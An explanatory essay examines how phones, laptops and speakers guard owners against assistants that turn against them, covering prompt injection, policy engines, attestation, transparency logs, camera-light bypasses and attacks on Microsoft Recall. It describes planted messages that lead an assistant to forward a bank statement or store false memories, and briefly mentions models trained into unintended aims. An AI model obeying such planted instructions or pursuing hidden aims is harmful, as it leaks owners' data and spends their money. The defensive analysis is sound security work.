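# Device makers' protections against an assistant that works against its owner, and how they can be checked

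## What these protections are meant to stop, and how software is checked

Phones, computers and home speakers now carry assistants, which are programs built on an AI model that read the owner's data and act for them, such as by sending a message or placing an order. The owner is the person who uses the device and whose interests the software should serve. The vendor is the company that makes the device or its operating system and signs its updates. Vendors generally say that their products contain protections that keep working even if the assistant goes wrong. These protections are a mix of indicator lights, operating system rules and cryptographic checks on distant servers, and owners see very little of them at work. Whether an owner has good reason to rely on a protection depends on what it stops and what people outside the company can find out about it.

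Suppose an owner asks the assistant on her phone to book a table at a tapas restaurant, invite her book club and order a birthday present for one of its members. The restaurant request comes from *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust*, a 2025 essay by the campaign group Privacy International. According to the essay, such errands require access to the messaging or email app, the calendar, the contacts and the phone's location. Ordering the present also requires a payment card. If the assistant operates the shop's app by looking at the screen, it sees whatever else is displayed there. Privacy International compares the access of such a program to an operating system's, and that is broad access for a program that also reads messages from strangers.

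### Four ways an assistant comes to act against its owner

An attacker can hijack an assistant without any access to the phone. For example, a stranger sends a message containing an instruction to forward the owner's last bank statement to a certain address. The assistant has to read the message to do its job, and it follows the instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The hijacked assistant is still running exactly the code that the vendor shipped. Díaz, Kern and Olive point out in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* (2025) that the planted commands run with the user's own authority, and that an assistant with a memory may store one as a "fact" that affects later, unrelated tasks.

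Tampering changes the assistant's code. Malware might replace part of it on the phone, or someone with access to the vendor's servers might alter the copy that runs there.

The model can also go wrong without an attacker. If the owner says "email Mike about the project update", the assistant may pick the wrong Mike (an example from Díaz and colleagues), or it may misread the buttons on a complicated web page and buy something by accident. This category also includes more troubling faults, in which training has left a model with aims that its makers did not intend, because the software is genuine and no outsider has interfered.

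Finally, the vendor can direct the assistant against the owner, either by its own choice or because a government has ordered it to. This doesn't require a break-in, because the vendor can ship an update with a valid signature and the device will install it. Privacy International reports a mild case in which Amazon removed the option that let owners of its Echo speakers stop the devices from sending data to Amazon, explaining that its new AI features needed the company's cloud. The group also worries about companies that make both the assistant and the operating system. An operating system can limit what an outside developer's assistant does, but a company has less reason to limit its own assistant.

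A protection against one of these dangers may do nothing about the others. A phone that runs only code signed by the vendor stops most tampering. It does not stop hijacking or fix a faulty model, because the assistant's signature is valid in both cases, and it does not protect against the vendor, who holds the signing key. A spending limit in the operating system caps the damage from an assistant that is hijacked or makes mistakes, but the vendor can raise the limit in the next update. One danger can also lead to another. If a hijacked assistant has the right to install software, the attacker can use it to tamper with the phone. An owner therefore learns very little from the claim that an assistant is "secure" unless the vendor specifies which dangers it is protected against.

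### Rules inside the model and rules outside it

In the example of the present, the vendor wants the assistant to spend no more than $500. The vendor can put that rule either in the system instructions, which are the text a developer gives the model along with the user's request, or in ordinary software that sits between the model and the payment function.

The rule is weaker than it looks when it is written into the instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types database code into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation.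 It receives the vendor's rule, the owner's request and the stranger's message as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it only predicts the next token. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever be able to prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection.

Developers can partly protect a model by training it to ignore many example attacks. They also add smaller "guard" models that scan incoming text for anything resembling an instruction. Díaz and colleagues recommend both techniques but acknowledge that neither gives an absolute guarantee, because new attacks can fool a model and its failures are hard to predict.

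So they add what Google calls a policy engine, which is conventional code outside the model that intercepts each action before it happens. In their example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the owner to confirm any purchase between $100 and $500. It applies these rules regardless of the model's reasons, so an assistant that is hijacked, confused or wrong still cannot buy a $600 television.

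The assistant can still buy something for $90, and it can do so ten times unless the rule adds purchases together. Fixed rules also handle context badly. If the owner asked for a summary of a document to go to a colleague, sending an email after reading it is what she wants. If the assistant is following a planted instruction, sending the email is theft. Díaz and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell the two apart with a simple rule. David C reports a stricter rule from an online discussion, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. This would stop the assistant from sending out the bank statement, but it would also prevent much of what people want assistants to do. Organising a book club, for example, requires reading what the members write and then acting on it.

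The idea of a checkpoint that programs cannot get round is much older than AI assistants. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them would run hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the Air Force, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

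Anderson then applied this standard to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory. But every program relied on the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor would not have met the standard either, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

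A language model with billions of parameters fails the size test by a much wider margin. On these criteria it cannot guard the payment function, however well it behaves in trials. A policy engine might qualify, if the vendor keeps it small and ensures that nothing can reach the payment function without going through it. Even then, its rules could still be bad. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* distinguishes the rules about who may do what from the monitor that enforces them, and even a flawless monitor will enforce a badly chosen spending limit.

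Anderson added that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements. Engineers now call that apparatus the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a protection to hold. "Trusted" here means that the protection depends on a component, whether or not the component deserves trust. For the $500 limit, the base includes the policy engine, the core of the operating system that keeps other programs from altering the engine, the processor, and the code that starts the phone. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a 2026 post about the servers that handle its assistant's heavier requests, includes every component from the firmware up to the application code in the base. An assistant that runs with the operating system's own privileges, exempt from its checks, is also part of the base,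 which is a good reason not to give it those privileges.

### Fingerprints, signatures and attestation

All of this assumes that the device runs the policy engine the vendor describes. Checking that begins with a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short number (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same number. The hash used to identify a piece of software is called its measurement. If two copies have the same measurement, they are identical to the last bit, but the measurement doesn't show what the software does.

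The vendor computes a file's digital signature from the file's hash and a private key that it keeps secret. Every phone carries the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but not make one. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key approved exactly this file, but that could be a thief, an employee acting alone, or the vendor under orders. The signature also doesn't show that other owners received the same file. The site transparency.dev, which covers public software logs, illustrates this gap with a download service that checks each file against a published hash. The service's servers could still send certain users a malicious program and a matching hash, and those users would notice nothing.

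Secure boot checks a chain of signatures each time the phone starts. Code in read-only memory checks the signature on the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The bootloader checks the kernel, the operating system's core, and the kernel can check what comes after it. If a check fails, the phone stops booting, which keeps unsigned code from starting. Secure boot does not detect bugs in signed code that an attacker could use to take over later, and it does not report its result to any person or machine outside the phone.

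For outsiders to learn something, the device has to keep a record. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe a similar chain in which each stage measures the next before starting it, and in which later stages cannot alter what earlier ones recorded. One common method uses a register $r$ in a security chip that software can only extend. When a stage reports a new measurement $m$, the chip computes

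$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values end to end. A malicious kernel can push further measurements into the register, but it cannot undo the one that the bootloader made of it.

Remote attestation sends this record to another machine. The hardware signs the measurements with a key installed by the manufacturer, and the other machine checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects. The check depends on that hardware key, the root of trust. Anyone who extracts it can sign measurements of software that the machine isn't running, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible. Apple says that, for components that could leak user data, its newest servers rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so that one stolen key should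 not be enough to fake the measurements.

Attestation has two more gaps that matter for assistants. A measurement taken at startup describes the software as it was then. If an attacker later takes over a program through a bug, or an assistant reads a malicious message, the machine still attests to the original software. Attestation also serves whoever does the checking, who may not be the owner. For example, Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer using it to keep the details of its AI model from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves".

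### Public logs and rebuilt programs

If the vendor supplies the expected values privately, an attestation shows only that the server runs something the vendor has approved, and the vendor could approve a special version for one targeted owner.

A transparency log makes the approvals public. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove them without detection. A good reason to want one, given by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, is that people who rely on an operator also rely on whoever will control it in the future. Sigsum, a project that logs signed checksums, aims to detect unwanted use of a signing key. A thief or a coerced vendor can still sign a malicious version, but if phones reject anything missing from the log, that version has to appear there, where others can find it.

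People often check one property of a log and assume they have checked them all. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates four checks: that an entry is in the log, that the log has only ever grown, that everyone sees the same log, and that the entries are honest. Cryptographic proofs settle the first two. For the third, Valsorda's *Building a transparent keyserver* uses witnesses, outside parties that countersign the state of the log after confirming that it is consistent with everything they saw before. An operator could then show one owner a private version only if enough witnesses colluded.

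The hard part is checking that the log's entries are honest, because somebody has to inspect them. transparency.dev compares a log to a shop's security cameras. If nobody watches the footage, thefts go unnoticed, and the recording only helps to reconstruct them later. Whoever inspects the log also has to download every entry, since a search service could leave out a dishonest one.

They may find only a hash, which nobody can turn back into a program. Reproducible builds help because the vendor publishes the source code and arranges the build so that anyone who compiles that source with the same tools gets the shipped binary (the file the machine runs), bit for bit. The log for the USB Armory, a computer the size of a memory stick, records the source version, the tools and the resulting hash for each firmware release, so that anyone can repeat the build and compare hashes.

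A match shows that the binary came from that source. Someone still has to read the source, and a corrupt compiler could insert the same extra code in both builds. As early as 1972, Anderson asked for compilers certified free of "trap-doors", or for independent checks on their output. An AI model has no source code in this sense. Training produces a large file of numbers, and rebuilding the program around that file doesn't show how the model will behave.

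### A phone checks a server

Together these parts let a phone decide whether to send its owner's messages to a distant machine. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced a system of this kind in 2024, for requests that need a larger model than the phone can run. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's rule that devices send data only to machines "that can cryptographically attest to running publicly listed software". In simplified form, and with a log of one million entries, the check goes like this:

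1. The phone sends the server a fresh random number. The server's hardware returns the measurement $m$ of its software, the same random number and a public encryption key, all under one signature. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
2. The phone checks the signature with a manufacturer's certificate that it already holds. If the signature is valid, and nobody has stolen the hardware key, the server is running software with measurement $m$.
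3. The phone obtains the log's current root, a single hash that stands for all million entries, and checks the signatures of the log's operator and the witnesses on it.
4. The server supplies a proof that $m$ is in the log. The proof consists of about 20 hashes, and the phone uses them to recompute the root.
5. If the result matches, the phone encrypts the messages with the key from step 1 and sends them.

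The small number in step 4 comes from the way the operator builds the root. It hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash is left. Each round halves the number of hashes, and since $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, a million entries take 20 rounds. (Computer scientists call the structure a Merkle tree.) To get from its own entry to the root, the phone needs only the neighbouring hash at each level. It starts with $h_0 = H(m)$ and computes

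$$h_1 = H(h_0 \,\|\, s_1), \quad h_2 = H(h_1 \,\|\, s_2), \quad \ldots, \quad h_{20} = H(h_{19} \,\|\, s_{20})$$

where $s_1$ to $s_{20}$ are the hashes in the proof. (At some levels the neighbour goes on the left instead of the right, depending on the entry's position.) If $h_{20}$ equals the signed root, $m$ is in the log. At 32 bytes per hash the whole proof takes 640 bytes, where a list of all million measurements would take 32 megabytes.

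Now suppose someone has altered the server's software, so that its measurement is $m'$. The same 20 hashes lead to a different root, and finding another 20 that lead to the right one would require breaking the hash function, so the phone sends nothing. To get the messages, the attacker would have to enter $m'$ in the public log.

If all five steps succeed, the phone has confirmed which software the server started with and that the public can look it up, but not that the software is good. Every step would still succeed if the logged version copied each message to a third party. As transparency.dev puts it, "Lies can also be recorded in logs", and Birkholz and colleagues qualify "a good state" with "for some value of 'good'". According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can download the binaries for each release and verify the log's consistency. Yet Apple also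 states that its devices accept only server software that Apple has approved, so the company still decides what runs, although the log makes its choices public. The phone that performs the five steps also runs the vendor's code, so an update could remove the check.

An owner can ask four questions about any such protection: what enforces it, whom it works against, what evidence of it reaches people outside the company, and who has checked it. The $500 limit, for example, might be enforced by a policy engine and work against a hijacked or mistaken assistant but not against the vendor. The evidence would be an occasional confirmation prompt, which is little evidence that every payment passes through the engine. Privacy International wants users and third parties to audit assistants regularly, but even a rigorous test can settle less than it seems to. Anderson described "tiger teams", groups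 that tried to break into computer systems to test them. The panel knew of none that had failed, but Anderson held that if a team did fail, the system's security was simply unknown.

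## Camera and microphone lights

The recording light is the easiest protection in a phone or laptop for an owner to check, because she can open the camera app and see whether the light comes on. But this doesn't test whether a program could record her secretly, which is when she most needs the light. In *iSeeYou*, Brocker and Checkoway (2014) studied the iSight camera built into Apple's older computers. Its light came on every time an owner opened the camera app, but they wrote a program that could record video with the light off, without administrator rights.

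### How the iSight light failed

The iSight had two main chips. An image sensor took the pictures, and a microcontroller (a small processor with its own program, called firmware) passed them to the computer over USB. A wire ran from the microcontroller to the sensor's standby input. A high voltage on this wire put the sensor into standby, and a low voltage let it send pictures. Apple connected the light to the same wire, so the light came on whenever the voltage was low. The firmware could not use the wire to wake the sensor without also turning on the light.

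However, two bits in the sensor's settings register could make the sensor ignore the standby wire. Firmware that set those bits could leave the wire's voltage high, which kept the light off, while the sensor went on sending pictures.

To exploit this, an attacker had to replace the camera's firmware, which was easy. The camera had no permanent storage for firmware, so the computer loaded it over USB whenever the camera powered up. After that, the microcontroller accepted replacement firmware from almost any program at any time, without checking a signature. Apple's App Sandbox could block such requests, but only from programs that opted into it, and an attacker had no reason to opt in. Brocker and Checkoway used the same method to make the camera act as a keyboard and type commands into the computer.

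The flaw affected the iMac G5 and the early Intel iMacs, MacBooks and MacBook Pros made until roughly 2008. Brocker and Checkoway make no claim about later cameras.

People with a strong interest in disabling webcam lights had apparently missed all this. Brocker and Checkoway quote a 2013 forum thread in which people who spied on others through webcams told each other that the light was part of the hardware and nobody could turn it off. This illustrates Anderson's point about tiger teams that fail.

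Better firmware could not have fixed the cameras already sold, because the microcontroller's hardware handled requests to replace the firmware without involving the firmware itself. Brocker and Checkoway instead wrote an add-on for the Mac's kernel that blocked these requests, although an attacker with administrator rights could bypass it. They reported the flaw to Apple in July 2013. Apple employees followed up several times but did not tell them of any planned fix.

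For new cameras, they proposed connecting the light to the sensor's power supply or to the reset line that keeps the sensor inactive. They also suggested a small circuit that keeps the light on as long as the sensor's output signals keep changing, but warned that software can often change what those signals mean, which would repeat the iSight mistake. They wanted cameras to store their firmware permanently, refuse unwanted replacements and accept only signed updates.

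### What an attacker has to control

If the light shares the sensor's power supply, software cannot turn on one without the other. An attacker who wants to record unseen needs physical access to the machine to cover, break or rewire the light. Malware can still take a single picture so quickly that the owner may not notice the light.

If firmware controls the light, an attacker who wants to keep it off needs control of the firmware or of any program the firmware takes commands from. Logitech's QuickCam Pro 9000 had a setting that turned its light off. Brocker and Checkoway call such settings a very bad idea, because malware can use any control the owner has. Firmware can also control the iSight's light, despite the wire. An owner can't tell by looking at a light whether firmware controls it.

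Phones usually have no separate light, so the operating system draws a dot on the screen. Since iOS 14, released in 2020, iPhones have shown a green dot when an app uses the camera and an orange one when it uses only the microphone. Ordinary apps cannot suppress the dots, so an attacker who wants to record without showing a dot has to control the part of the system that draws them.

Steffin and Classen (2025), in *Modern iOS Security Features*, made the dot disappear on an iPhone 8 running iOS 16.7.10 by feeding empty data to the background service that manages the camera and microphone. They first had to jailbreak the phone, removing Apple's restrictions so that they could alter running programs. Apps could exchange messages with this service, so Steffin and Classen think a capable attacker might have been able to take it over. Apple has since split it into several services with fewer privileges.

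Commercial spyware does something similar. *How Predator spyware defeats iOS recording indicators* (Avraham and Ke, 2026), an analysis for the security firm Jamf, examines samples of Predator, a product of Intellexa and Cytrox. The Record's *Research* links Predator to the surveillance of politicians and activists around the world. The spyware intercepts the report that a sensor has become active before the iPhone's home-screen program can act on it, so neither dot appears, and the phone otherwise works normally. An unused function in the samples would have hidden the indicators directly, but with two separate interventions instead of one.

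Predator can only do this on a phone that its operators have already broken into completely. Avraham and Ke say it needs kernel-level access and the ability to insert code into system programs, and they stress that they found no new flaw in iOS. The part of Predator that records internet calls can't hide the dot by itself, so an operator has to switch on the hiding function first.

This is far more access than a prompt injection gives. If a malicious message causes an assistant with only an app's privileges to turn on the microphone, the assistant has to request access through iOS like any other app, and the orange dot appears. The older design therefore works against a hijacked or mistaken assistant if the owner is looking at the screen, but not against an attacker who has taken over the kernel.

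### Apple's isolated indicator

Apple has since tried to close this gap with the MacBook Neo, a 2026 laptop that has an on-screen dot instead of a separate camera light. According to *Mac on-screen camera indicator light*, a two-sentence entry in Apple's security guide, the design should prevent untrusted software from using the camera without visibly lighting the dot, "even with root or kernel privileges" (root means administrator rights). Apple attributes this to a combination of system software and dedicated parts of the A18 Pro chip, but does not explain how they work together.

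Most of the explanation of how the dot works comes from outside Apple. Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026) quotes the developer Guilherme Rambo, who says the dot runs in an exclave. Exclaves are parts of the system that the main kernel can call on through a narrow interface but cannot read or change. According to Rambo, the exclave draws the dot directly onto the screen hardware, for the microphone as well as the camera. He considers it "almost as secure" as a hardware light.

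Normally a kernel can reach all of a computer's memory, because it controls the page tables, the records of which memory each program may use. On recent Apple chips, a component called the Secure Page Table Monitor controls them instead. According to Apple's *Operating system integrity*, this monitor runs at a higher privilege level than the kernel and protects the tables even from an attacker who can write to kernel memory. Steffin and Classen found that the monitor assigns memory to separate domains and restricts what the kernel can do with memory outside its own domain. A second, much smaller kernel runs the exclaves in one of these domains.

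According to a comment in Apple's published source code, the command that starts a sensor also causes any indicators to display. If the rest of the system works this way, an attacker who controls the main kernel can still request a recording, but the request turns on the dot. To record without turning on the dot, the attacker would have to break the exclave, the small kernel, the monitor or the hardware beneath them. The main kernel is no longer in the trusted computing base for the dot, which is an improvement because kernels are large and attackers regularly find bugs in them.

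Apple's entry confirms the design only for the MacBook Neo. For other devices, the evidence comes from Rambo's findings. 9to5Mac reported in 2024 that he had found the new indicator on the M4 iPad Pro, and later reported the same for the iPhone 16 models, which use the A18 chip. The writer Random Augustine, quoted in *Apple Exclaves*, says exclaves are not active on processors before the M4 and A18. An iPhone 15 should therefore still have the older dot. Recent MacBook Pros and Airs have a separate light beside the camera.

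Avraham and Ke do not say which iPhone models the Predator samples targeted, and do not mention exclaves. If Rambo is right, Predator's method should fail on the newer devices, because the home-screen program no longer has final control over the dot. This is an inference. Steffin and Classen report no attack on the new indicator, and they could not determine exactly how it reaches the screen because Apple had removed the relevant source code. Antid0te's *Is the Secure Kernel really secure?* complains that Apple's devices offer no way to inspect the small kernel while it runs. Antid0te has some interest in making this complaint, since it sells tools and training for this kind of research, but the complaint fits what Steffin and Classen found.

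TidBITS's *What’s New in Apple’s Platform Security Guide* argues that researchers and criminals examine Apple's products so constantly that the company could not hide a lie about security. This seems fairly persuasive about deliberate lies but is weaker on honest mistakes, because Brocker and Checkoway reported the iSight flaw about five years after Apple had replaced the affected models.

In *Apple's Camera Indicator Lights* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the new indicator really well-designed. But one of his readers points out that a full-screen game could turn the corner of the screen green and use the camera only while it is green. The exclave would still draw its dot, but the owner would not notice it. A separate light avoids this problem because no program can draw around it. Another reader worries that a government could force Apple to disable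 the dot. Apple writes and signs the software that draws the dot, so the exclave does not protect the owner against Apple. If a light shares the sensor's power supply, an update could not make the sensor run without the light on a laptop the owner already has.

### Switches that cut off the microphone

A smart speaker listens for its wake word all day, so a light that showed when the microphone was active would stay on all day. Makers instead provide a mute control, which prevents recording rather than just reporting it, so the owner doesn't have to watch for a light. But a muted speaker can't pick up her requests, so the control protects her only while she isn't using the assistant.

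Mute controls differ as much as lights do. A software mute button relies on a program to stop using the microphone. Schneier on Security's *Video Conferencing Apps Sometimes Ignore the Mute Button* (2022) covers research into what these apps do with microphone data after the user clicks mute. Home Assistant describes a stronger arrangement on its own voice device, which has a physical mute switch as well as a software button. When the switch is set to mute, the software button cannot turn the microphone back on.

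Even a physical switch may depend on software to work. One of Schneier's readers had a laptop with what its maker called a hardware switch for Wi-Fi, and it seemed to work reliably. After he replaced Windows with Linux, he could turn the Wi-Fi on and off regardless of the switch's position. The switch had presumably just sent a signal that Windows was programmed to act on.

Someone has to open a device to check whether its mute light can be trusted. Hackaday (2021) describes how the blog Electronupdate did this with Amazon's Echo Flex, a small smart speaker whose mute button turns on a red light. Hackaday notes that anyone who wanted to eavesdrop would fake the light too. *Is the Amazon Echo Flex mute button real or fake?* (2021) explains how Electronupdate traced the button's signal across the circuit board to a few tiny components beside the microphone, then opened their packages to identify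 the chips inside. One contained two flip-flops, circuits that each store a single bit. A circuit like this can store whether the last press meant "mute" without using software.

An examiner who finds such a circuit also has to establish that it cuts the microphone's power or its output, and that the speaker's main processor has no other connection through which it could undo the mute. If the processor can reset the stored bit, a hacked speaker can unmute itself. The red light should depend on the same circuit, or it could stay on while the microphone works. Someone with the right equipment can check all of this without Amazon's cooperation, which is not true of the exclave. But a teardown usually destroys the device, and its result applies only to that version of the circuit board, which the maker may change in the next production run.

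### What happens to the recording

Even a perfect light wouldn't show most of what an owner wants to know about her assistant. Suppose she asks it to transcribe an hour-long meeting. The orange dot stays on for the hour, as she expects. If the assistant then sends the transcript to a stranger because of an instruction hidden in an email, the dot looks no different. It also doesn't show whether the recording stays on the phone or goes to the vendor's servers, how long anyone keeps it, or who listens to it.

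Even a working camera light doesn't always stop the recording. In 2008 the Lower Merion School District gave its students MacBooks with software that let officials take pictures remotely. Over the next 18 months the officials took more than 30,000 pictures. Brocker and Checkoway note that the light worked as intended and flashed briefly each time. Some teachers were so worried that they covered the cameras on their own laptops, but the officials kept taking pictures.

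An assistant can also learn a great deal by reading the owner's messages or copying what is on her screen. Neither uses the camera or microphone, so no light comes on.

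## Microsoft Recall and its encrypted screenshots

Recall is a Windows 11 feature that takes a picture of the screen, called a snapshot, every few seconds so that the owner can later search for anything she has seen. It runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a processor designed for AI models. Software on the PC reads the text in each snapshot. It also converts text and images into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that a search for "Spanish food" can find a page about tapas. According to Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), Recall also saves the time, the text in the window's title bar and how long the owner spent in each app. An icon in the corner of the screen shows when Recall is saving snapshots, but not who reads them afterwards.

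Microsoft says that Recall keeps the snapshots on the PC and doesn't send them to the company or anyone else. The owner therefore relies on the PC to keep every other program on it from reading the snapshots, but she doesn't have to rely on a distant server. Malware that reaches a PC can usually read the owner's files and watch what she does from then on. With Recall, it might also get snapshots from the months before it arrived, including things she never chose to save, such as a bank balance or a message the sender has since deleted.

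### The 2024 version

Before Microsoft's planned release of Recall on 18 June 2024, researchers got hold of early versions and found that they kept the text from snapshots in an ordinary database file. Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) called the data trivially easy to steal. Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher, released a tool called TotalRecall that copied and displayed everything Recall had recorded. "The database is unencrypted. It's all plain text," he told WIRED for *This Hacker Tool Extracts All the Data Collected by Windows’ New Recall*.

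Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, ran ordinary data-stealing malware on a PC with Recall. In the account that Willison (2024) quotes, Microsoft's security software detected the malware but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the malware had stolen the Recall data.

Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) nevertheless described the snapshots as encrypted. Microsoft probably meant whole-disk encryption, which protects the data on a stolen laptop. Once the owner has signed in, Windows decrypts files for any program she runs, so disk encryption doesn't stop malware from reading them. In the same post, Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless the owner turned it on, that she would have to prove she was present before searching, and that it had encrypted the search database. On 13 June, five days before the release, Microsoft withdrew Recall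 from the launch and limited it to volunteers who test early versions of Windows. It released a rebuilt version to owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025.

### How the rebuilt version works

Suppose the owner wants to find a restaurant page that she looked at last month. In simplified form, the design that Microsoft published in September 2024 works like this:

1. When the PC starts, it measures its startup software. Recall's encryption keys depend on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, and the PC cannot release them if it did not start securely.
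2. Recall encrypts each snapshot with a separate key. It protects those keys inside a virtualization-based security (VBS) enclave.
3. The owner opens Recall and signs in with Windows Hello, which recognises her face or fingerprint.
4. The enclave decrypts what it needs and carries out the search.
5. A background program called the Snapshot Service receives the results from the enclave, and the Recall window displays them.
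6. After a time-out, the owner has to sign in again to see more.

An enclave is an area of memory and computation designed so that the rest of the system cannot read or change it. A VBS enclave relies on a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows that controls which memory each part of the system can reach. Microsoft says neither the Windows kernel nor an administrator can get into the enclave. Apple's Secure Page Table Monitor, which protects the on-screen camera dot, serves a similar purpose.

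This is a large improvement on a readable file. A thief with the laptop, another person with an account on the same PC, or malware that copied the database while the owner was away would get only encrypted data they couldn't read. Microsoft also limits how quickly a program can repeat its requests, and it keeps Recall's security settings in the enclave so that malware cannot quietly weaken them.

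After the owner has set up Recall, Windows accepts a PIN instead of her face or fingerprint to open it, in case the sensor breaks. Someone who knows her PIN, such as a partner, could presumably open Recall without her. That person might also be able to do this remotely, because Recall doesn't block remote desktop software, according to a summary of tests by the technology site Chipp.in.

A filter is also meant to keep passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers out of the snapshots, which helps even if the enclave fails. Chipp.in reports that The Register tested the filter and found it "good, but not good enough". In that test, the filter left out most sensitive screens, but the tester could trick Recall into saving some.

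Microsoft says the time-out restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with the owner's sign-in, meaning a program that runs unnoticed on the PC until she unlocks Recall and then takes the data. Such a program doesn't need to break the encryption, because the owner unlocks Recall herself. Step 5 creates the same danger, since the snapshots leave the enclave there in readable form. Microsoft runs the Snapshot Service as a protected process, which means Windows shields its memory from other programs, but Microsoft describes the Recall window as "untrusted".

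In a security design, a component is untrusted if the protection holds even when that component is hostile. The encryption keys are protected from a hostile window because it never receives them, but the window must receive a readable picture to display a snapshot, so the snapshots can't be fully protected from it.

### Who checked the design

Microsoft says that its offensive security team spent months reviewing Recall and trying to break into it, and that it hired an outside security company to do a design review and a penetration test. The September 2024 post doesn't name the company, link to a report or describe any findings, so an owner can't tell from it what the company examined or whether Microsoft fixed any problems it found.

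In April 2025, as Microsoft was bringing Recall back, Beaumont complained that there had been "zero published research" on it in almost a year and that news articles were repeating Microsoft's claims. Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows* quotes his complaint, along with his view that Microsoft had improved both the security and the setup process. The same month, the University of Pennsylvania's information security office strongly urged its Windows administrators to disable Recall, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security red flags* (2026).

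### What TotalRecall Reloaded could read

On 6 March 2026 Hagenah sent Microsoft a new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, with its source code and instructions for reproducing his results. He had looked at what happens to the snapshots after they leave the enclave and go to AIXHost.exe, the program that draws the Recall timeline on the screen. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, Windows doesn't verify that only approved code runs inside this program, doesn't confine it to a sandbox, and doesn't stop the owner's other programs from interfering with it.

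As a result, malware with the same rights as any program the owner starts can reach the snapshots through AIXHost.exe. It doesn't need administrator rights or a flaw in the Windows kernel. What it can get depends on whether the owner has signed in to Recall.

After she signs in, the tool can read the snapshots, the text taken from them and the accompanying data. Hagenah wrote in a LinkedIn post, quoted in CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026), that the tool extracts everything Recall has ever captured. The tool can wait for her to open Recall, or it can trigger the sign-in request itself and rely on her to approve it. Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* reports that the access can continue long after she stops using Recall.

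Without any sign-in, the tool gets much less. According to Windows Central, it can still take the most recent snapshots, read some information about the database, and delete the whole database. Deleting the database wouldn't expose the owner's secrets, but iTnews points out that it could hamper a forensic investigation. Access to the recent snapshots is more of a problem for Microsoft, which had said that snapshots are available only after the owner signs in.

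Hagenah calls the enclave "rock solid" and the encryption sound, but he did not attack either of them, so his assessment is no substitute for the independent test that Microsoft never published. His tool shows that an attacker doesn't have to break the enclave, but it doesn't test whether a determined attacker could.

Beaumont had also tested the current version, and on 11 March he wrote that an ordinary program could read the database and that no security software had raised an alert. CSO Online treats this short post as support for Hagenah, and it may well be, but Beaumont doesn't explain in it how he ran the test or whether he had signed in first.

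### Whether it counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft closed Hagenah's case on 3 April and classified the behaviour as not a vulnerability. A spokesperson later said the issue did not "represent a bypass of a security boundary or unauthorized access to data". A security boundary is a separation that the vendor commits to defending, so a way across it counts as a flaw to be fixed. Microsoft therefore doesn't deny that the tool works, only that it had promised to stop such a tool.

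Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) gives the reasoning behind this: Windows is designed to let programs interact, and antivirus software depends on it. The argument has merit, because Windows has long separated users from one another much more strictly than it separates a single user's programs. Malware running as the owner can already open her documents and copy the screen while she looks at her bank account. If Microsoft treated every such possibility as a vulnerability, it would have to redesign most of Windows. Microsoft also disclosed the weak point in the 2024 post, which says that the Recall window operates outside the enclave.

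PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* quotes Hagenah's answer: "the vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early". He says his tool waits for the owner to sign in and then takes her data, which is exactly what Microsoft said the design would restrict.

On this point Hagenah has the stronger case, and most of the evidence for it comes from Microsoft's own post. Malware that rides along with a sign-in is almost by definition already running on the owner's PC, usually under her account. Microsoft set out to restrict that malware, so it can't then treat the theft as outside the design because the malware runs under her account. Microsoft's reply is also hard to reconcile with its handling of the Snapshot Service. It made that service a protected process specifically to limit malicious access to decrypted data outside the enclave, but then let the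 same data pass to a program without that protection.

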